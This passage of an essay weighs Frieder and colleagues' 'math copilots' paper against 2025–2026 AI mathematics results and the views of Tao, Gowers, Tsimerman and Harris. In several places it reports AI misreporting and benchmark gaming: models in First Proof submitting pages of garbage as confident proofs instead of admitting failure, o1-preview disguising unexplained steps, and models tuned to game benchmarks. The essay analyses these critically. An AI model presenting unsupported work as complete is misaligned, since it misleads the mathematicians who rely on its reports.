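The contest checks numerical answers, so it can't show whether the reasoning behind them was sound. Three months earlier, Frieder and colleagues had written that collecting competition problems and checking only a "final answer" would not ensure progress towards a usable copilot. Frieder could therefore be surprised by the score without giving up any of that argument. But the same reasoning would let Frieder discount almost any contest result, so a fair test of the argument has to come from mathematical research.

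### What Frieder said afterwards

In the May 2025 talk on copilots, two months after the test, Frieder called for new benchmarks for "pointing LLMs to hill-climb in the direction of Math Copilots", where hill-climbing means improving a score bit by bit. The idea is that developers will work on whatever they can measure, so a benchmark for the neglected parts of research would draw effort towards them. The conference page has no slides, and the abstract doesn't describe what the proposed BeyondProof benchmark would contain.

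In July 2025 Frieder gave a second talk, *AIMO Remarks*, in which he reported that open models are rapidly catching up with proprietary ones where researchers agree on the right benchmark, and that both have "comparable limitations" where researchers do not agree. The first finding is compatible with the o3-preview results, which showed a gap that was still wide but measured it against free models running on modest hardware. The second is harder to assess because, without an agreed way to measure an ability, it is difficult to establish that two groups of models lack it to the same degree. The abstract lists no tasks on which Frieder had compared them.

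Frieder and colleagues revised the copilots paper in December 2025, a year after they first posted it. In the original abstract, they called for a "paradigm shift" away from datasets that pair a theorem with its finished proof. In the new abstract, they still call for data about how people find proofs, and they add Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In mathematics, this means a model's score can rise faster than its usefulness, because developers tune the model to the benchmark.

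Goodhart's law is a natural addition after a year of rapidly rising scores, and it helps explain how Frieder could accept the scores and still distrust the benchmarks. It also creates a problem for his own plans, because it applies as much to the new benchmarks he proposed in the May talk for LLMs to optimize against as to the old ones. A test of motivated proofs, for example, might produce models that have learned to write "it is natural to consider" before an unexplained step. The trial with o1-preview had already shown something similar. Fresh problems and human graders make such tricks harder, but they cost more.

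The AIMO Prize moved in that direction in 2026 with a contest in which experts graded full proofs. This fits the copilots paper, in which Frieder and colleagues judged that LLMs were not yet good enough at mathematics to grade it. They thought an LLM could at most grade with the help of detailed human annotations for each problem. Frieder had helped to try this in the IMO Small Challenge, a set of 100 combinatorics competition problems. The method was to rule out wrong proofs, which is easier than certifying correct ones.

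Frieder was also still using the term "copilots" in July 2026, when Frieder and Philip Vonderlind gave a tutorial called *Evaluating and Training LLMs for Math Copilots and Theorem Proving* at a large machine learning conference (Frieder and Vonderlind, 2026). The title is weak evidence, but it suggests that copilots remained the goal and that Frieder still considered them distinct from theorem proving.

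### Are universal models still out of reach?

The copilots paper's most vulnerable claim is that fully automated, universal models were "currently out of reach". Two sets of results on research mathematics tested this claim in 2026.

The first came from First Proof, a project set up by a team of leading mathematicians. Their motive was close to Frieder's, as they were responding to AI companies' liking for advanced mathematics as a benchmark, whether or not the benchmarks resembled the problems mathematicians work on. In February 2026 they gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their models, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes. A mathematician told Scientific American that all the models together solved "maybe eight" but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

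In the second batch, in June, the best single model got six or seven of the ten questions basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The two rounds used different questions, and the February figure pools every model's successes, so the results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. They do answer Frieder's point about abstraction, because a single system could handle most of these research questions. The magazine concluded that LLMs were becoming useful but deeply flawed research assistants, which is roughly what Frieder and colleagues had meant by early predecessors of copilots.

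Then, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, counted computer-checkable proof code with about 45% of the papers.

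This is very close to what Frieder and colleagues described in 2024, a system that needs only to be "directed to a mathematical result". Most of the problems got a single prompt, with no further conversation. The model made progress on roughly 9% of them, which is low for an assistant but remarkable for a machine working through a list of research problems. For the papers with complete Lean proofs, nobody has to trust the model or a fallible referee to get the proof right, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Hidden errors are still a concern in the other papers, about half of the total, as the sign error shows.

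Universal models had, then, come within reach for proving and refuting statements 22 months after Frieder and colleagues wrote that they were currently out of reach. The word "currently" keeps that sentence from being wrong, as it did the 2023 forecast, but a reader in December 2024 is unlikely to have taken it to mean less than two years. Frieder and colleagues also required a universal model to develop theories, though, and answers to problems supplied by others are poor evidence that a model can do that.

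The prediction that copilots would come first has held up better than it might seem. The general-purpose LLMs of 2026 converse in ordinary language, read images and use other software, so they meet much of the paper's definition of a copilot. Frieder and colleagues had expected developers to reach automation by running such models in loops, and agents that write, check and revise proofs work in roughly this way. The new systems have not clearly improved their users' understanding, which was the part of the definition they cared about most. Improving users' understanding may not be necessary for proving theorems.

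### Did the models need process data?

In 2024 Frieder and colleagues wrote that existing datasets "do not put LLMs on a trajectory to achieve general-purpose models". They also thought universal models were unlikely to appear without the proper data. Capable models have since appeared, but this doesn't refute their view, because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains on. The company may have privately followed the group's advice by paying mathematicians to write down how they think.

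Judging from AlphaProof and o1, the more likely source is the models' own attempts at problems. These attempts count as process data because they contain false starts and changes of strategy, but they don't record how mathematicians work, and nobody designed them to teach a model how to choose a definition or explain where an idea came from. If OpenAI's model learned mainly this way, Frieder and colleagues were right that training had to go beyond finished proofs but wrong about how much of the new material mathematicians would have to provide.

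In First Proof's February round, models often submitted pages of garbage as confident proofs instead of reporting that they had no proof. Human records might still help here, because mathematicians usually know when they are stuck, and a notebook of their abandoned attempts would show how they can tell. But a better checker during training might fix the same problem without any notebooks. To find out whether the human records help, someone would have to train the same model with and without them and compare how often it reports that it has no proof.

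## How do Frieder's expectations compare with those of Tao, Gowers and other mathematicians?

Terence Tao had noticed the same lack of human records. Around the end of 2024, he told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that AI systems were bad at learning from an approach that had failed. Epoch AI attributed this partly to mathematicians' habit of publishing only their best proofs. Frieder and colleagues made nearly the same argument in December 2024. This is not independent support, because Tao and Frieder's co-author Timothy Gowers both advise the AIMO Prize, and Frieder and colleagues thank Tao in the acknowledgements of the copilots paper.

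Frieder, Tao and Gowers all expect AI to start with routine steps and easier problems. They differ more on how long proofs will need a person's guidance. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, thinks that period is almost over.

| | What AI takes over first | Will proofs need human guidance? | What is left for mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frieder and co-authors, 2023–2024 | Exercises and single steps of research | Yes, until copilots are well established | Choosing questions and definitions |
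| Gowers, May 2026 | The easier open problems | Not for some problems in combinatorics | The insight that comes from solving hard problems |
| Tao, August 2026 | Problem solving, before theory building | Assumes a "reasonable" amount, without forecasting it | Absorbing results into the shared theory |
| Tsimerman, July–August 2026 | No particular order | Not beyond about two years | Unclear |

### Tao's forecasts

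Tao's first forecast was earlier and more specific than Frieder's. In June 2023, Tao wrote in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* that the AI of 2026, "when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". He assumed that the models would work with formal proof checkers, internet search and algebra software. On their own, the models of 2023 wrote nonsense that lacked the usual stylistic signs of a hopeless argument, so readers had to check it line by line.

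Tao's best-known remark, from September 2024, is about OpenAI's o1. He found that, with plenty of hints, o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas. He compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A month later, in an interview reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), he complained that people had misinterpreted this and said that o1 was not the equal of a graduate student in every way. By March 2026 Tao was describing current models as "ready for primetime", according to *Terence Tao*, a page on the website of OpenAI, which sells the models.

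The 2023 forecast has held up well, provided that "trustworthy" includes the outside checkers Tao had asked for. In late 2024, Tao told Epoch AI that AI was very unlikely to do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years, because people would first need a lot of experience working alongside it. Frieder and colleagues also expected copilots to come before universal models. Tao's caution has not held up well, because OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, mostly the result of single prompts, appeared about two years after his comments to Epoch AI.

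### Explaining a machine's counterexample

In July 2026 Tao gave a good example of what a mathematician can still do after a machine has settled a question. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn n complex numbers into n others using polynomial formulas. It says that if such a map is locally invertible, meaning that two different inputs close to each other never give the same output, then the whole map is invertible, so no two different inputs give the same output, however far apart.

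On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared the same day. One can check by hand in a few minutes that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map is locally invertible because its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere.

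The formula seems to have no clear motivation. The determinant could have had more than a thousand other terms, but they all cancel. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that this looked like "a massive miracle", and he set out to explain it with as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can arise in three ways, because L can be any of its three factors. The cubic alone therefore doesn't determine L and Q, so the multiplication map is not invertible. But if we already know roughly where L's root is, and Q does not share that root, we can still identify it after a small change to the cubic, because the roots move only slightly. The map is therefore locally invertible once a further condition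 fixes the scale (otherwise one could double L and halve Q without changing the cubic).

The remaining step is to get from pairs of polynomials to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao restricts the map to a three-dimensional slice and shows that a polynomial change of variables turns a well-chosen slice into ordinary space. He can verify this by calculation but admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

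This is close to the motivated proofs that Frieder and colleagues want models to write. A reader can see why someone might look for a counterexample among products of polynomials. Tao also points out the step that remains unexplained, whereas in Frieder's small trial o1-preview tended to disguise such steps. But like other motivated proofs, the post can't replace process data, because it doesn't show how Fable found the map. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations, so a model was helping a mathematician understand a result, as Frieder and colleagues hoped a copilot would.

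### Too many proofs

In August, Tao (2026) predicted in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that proofs would go from scarce to abundant. He assumes that AI will soon be able to do a good part of research, and asks what mathematicians should want from it. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has already sped up the first two, so proofs will accumulate faster than people can explain, referee or absorb them.

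Tao invokes Goodhart's law, as Frieder and colleagues did in their 2025 revision. He applies it less to AI developers than to the mathematical community, which has long used solved problems as a proxy for all its other goals. Better benchmarks would not be enough, because in Tao's view other mathematicians' acceptance of a result "cannot be optimized purely by the authors and their tools".

Like Frieder and colleagues, Tao wants people to record how they find proofs. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes a lecture in which Tao said that mathematicians could rely on outcomes alone until "we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process". Tao wants authors to report their false starts so that other people can learn from them. Frieder and colleagues want such reports mainly as training data, but the same notebook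 could serve both purposes.

Tao's essay also suggests that a dataset of motivated proofs should preserve signs of where the difficulty lies. In a paper by a person, the hard parts usually show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. When an AI polishes a proof, the difficult steps can look as easy as the routine ones. If Tao is right, a model that learned to motivate every step equally smoothly would still produce proofs that are hard to learn from.

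### What Lean is for

Frieder and colleagues discuss Lean mostly as a safe way to grade proofs and a source of training data. Tao also uses it to divide work among people who don't need to know or trust one another. The Equational Theories Project, which slides from Lean (2026) list as completed, examined which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. For example, x∘y = y∘x does not imply (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z), because averaging two numbers satisfies the first law but not the second. The order of the two numbers makes no difference, but averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

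There are about 22 million such questions. A contributor can settle one without understanding the others, and the organisers don't have to check the answer because Lean does. It doesn't matter whether the contributor is a professor, an amateur or a program. The slides describe a similar but harder case, in which Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified a proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it.

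Frieder's closest equivalent is the AIMO Prize, which also relies on thousands of outsiders. But its teams compete with rival models instead of each proving part of one theorem.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London thinks a formal proof can also serve as a basis for later work. Since 2024, he has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, funded by a five-year grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in eleven days. The proof has 13 million lines of code and 30,300 intermediate theorems. Buzzard ran the code and told Anthropic that such machine-written formal proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon", in a statement quoted in a forum thread by jlebar (2026). He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics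 from the result, which makes sense, since Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

The Fermat proof weakens the copilots paper's argument that too little mathematics is available in matching informal and formal versions. In under two weeks, a single project produced more than half as many formal theorems as there were examples in the largest collection mentioned in the paper, though someone would still have to match the theorems with ordinary text. The paper also argues that automation makes formal proofs unlike textbook arguments, and this problem is probably more serious for 13 million lines that no person wrote.

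Buzzard appears as an author in the text of the 2025 revision of the paper by Frieder and colleagues, but not in the list of sixteen authors that accompanies its abstract. It is therefore unclear whether Buzzard helped to write the revision, so it is poor evidence of what Buzzard thinks.

### Does a proof still need a mathematician?

Seventeen months after the copilots paper appeared, Gowers (2026) reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that a model had produced "PhD-level research in an hour or so" with no serious mathematical input from him.

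The questions came from a paper by Mel Nathanson about the sums you get by adding the members of a set of k whole numbers in pairs, where a number can pair with itself. The set {1, 2, 3} gives five different sums and {1, 2, 4} gives six. Nathanson had shown how to get every possible count of different sums using whole numbers below 2ᵏ, and asked whether smaller numbers would work. After 17 minutes, ChatGPT found a construction in which the numbers grow only like k². For k = 20, 2ᵏ is about a million, while the new construction needs numbers only up to some multiple of 400.

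Gowers then asked about sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already proved an exponential bound, and ChatGPT improved it to a polynomial one. This took just under two hours, including the write-up. Rajagopal judged the proof almost certainly correct and described its main idea as one to be proud of after a week or two of thought. Gowers thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis, but noted that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's work.

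On these problems, ChatGPT behaved much like the universal models that Frieder and colleagues had thought out of reach in the joint paper, though Gowers chose the questions, asked the model to keep going and sent the results to people who could check them. Gowers had never treated the need for human help as permanent. In the Epoch AI interviews, Gowers expected AI eventually to take "the human out of the loop". In 2025, after GPT-5 took 20 seconds to prove a statement that would have taken Gowers about an hour, Gowers welcomed a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI speeds up research but still needs people, according to *Another neat example of mundane LLM utility, by Tim Gowers on Twitter*. The joint paper gives no estimate of how long copilots would be useful before universal models replaced them, but Gowers seems to expect a short time.

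On other points, Gowers's post fits the paper well. ChatGPT improved on Nathanson's first result by using a more efficient set as a building block, an idea that becomes obvious only after redescribing the original argument. Gowers found it very hard to say whether the model had redescribed it. A motivated proof would have made the route clear. Gowers also noted that combinatorics usually starts from a definite question, while in other fields mathematicians start from a circle of ideas and have to tell the interesting observations from the dull ones. It was not obvious to him how LLMs would do at that. The paper makes a similar point about finding the right definitions.

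The post raises a problem for copilots that the paper's scheme doesn't address. Supervisors often start PhD students on gentle open problems, and LLMs can now solve many of these. Yet Gowers believes that people who have solved hard problems themselves will be better at using AI to solve others. If beginners lose the problems they learn on, fewer people will be able to judge a copilot's output, and Frieder's advice since 2023 has depended on people who can.

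Later in 2026, Gowers observed that almost all of the most celebrated LLM results were counterexamples, as The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports. This observation covers only a few months of results, so it is weak evidence of any lasting limit. But it helps explain why digestion has become so important, because a counterexample can settle a question without explaining the answer.

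### Tsimerman's challenge to the copilot

In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman said that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because the career they would train for may not exist. In *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, he expects AI "very shortly" to be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". By then he had announced a move to OpenAI's safety team, so he is not a neutral observer of the industry, though his forecast is also bad news for his own profession.

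Many mathematicians expect humans to keep building the theories. Yu Deng, another of the 2026 Fields Medallists, predicts that people will supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details, and that the meaning of "technical" will keep expanding. Tsimerman replies that people said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never advance from contests to research. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Tsimerman predicted in a July lecture that AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Frieder and colleagues gave finding the right definitions as their example of work that goes beyond proof search.

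Earlier predictions failed, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, but this doesn't show that AI will be able to build theories within two years. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told the newsletter that the evidence so far fits either a ceiling or continued progress. Opinions are changing quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI in December 2025 as useful mainly for writing and transcription, and said the following August that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

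The survey also describes a test proposed by Peter Sarnak that is relevant to this disagreement. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no access to outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using deep results in algebraic geometry, so a machine that succeeded would probably have to develop a substantial theory of its own.

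If Tsimerman is right, a copilot's help with finding proofs will matter only briefly, but its other job of improving the user's understanding could last much longer. The mathematician Daniel Litt imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain the answer to any question. These guides are very like Frieder's copilots. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would get to work at once, because they would still have to understand the answers. But the library would not satisfy everyone, because it would leave nothing to win, and Tsimerman says that up close "you just want to win".

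### Harris and the purpose of mathematics

Michael Harris, a number theorist, objects to treating mathematics as a contest that machines can win. In Boston Review in June 2026, he argued that mathematicians want understanding and do the work because they like it, while AI companies want a trophy on the way to more general and profitable systems. Proof checkers can reject invalid arguments, but on their own they "do not make us wiser". Frieder had made a similar complaint about popular benchmarks and would probably agree with much of this.

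Frieder and Harris disagree about the remedy. Frieder and colleagues want to turn more of mathematical practice into data so that models can learn from it. Harris thinks mathematical understanding depends on a shared culture, which suggests that no dataset could capture it. Harris also describes an email from the company Handshake AI that offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. Harris calls this alienated labour because the results belong to the firm that commissions the work. The email shows that companies pay mathematicians for training data, although this offer was for help with reading the literature, not for records of how people find proofs.

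The AIMO Prize's rule on sharing work publicly partly addresses the complaint about ownership, because no single firm would own openly shared process data. But any firm could train on it, including those Harris distrusts.

Even if Harris is right about the industry's motives and about why people do mathematics, Tsimerman may be right about what the industry's models will be able to do. If both are right, mathematics could end up with a vast literature and no community of experts who understand it, a risk Gowers has also described. William Thurston saw something similar on a small scale without any AI. Early in his career, he proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and explained so few of the ideas behind them, that other mathematicians left the subject. A copilot like the one Frieder wants could have explained those proofs to anyone who asked, but it might not have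 persuaded other mathematicians to stay in a field where someone else was solving all the problems.
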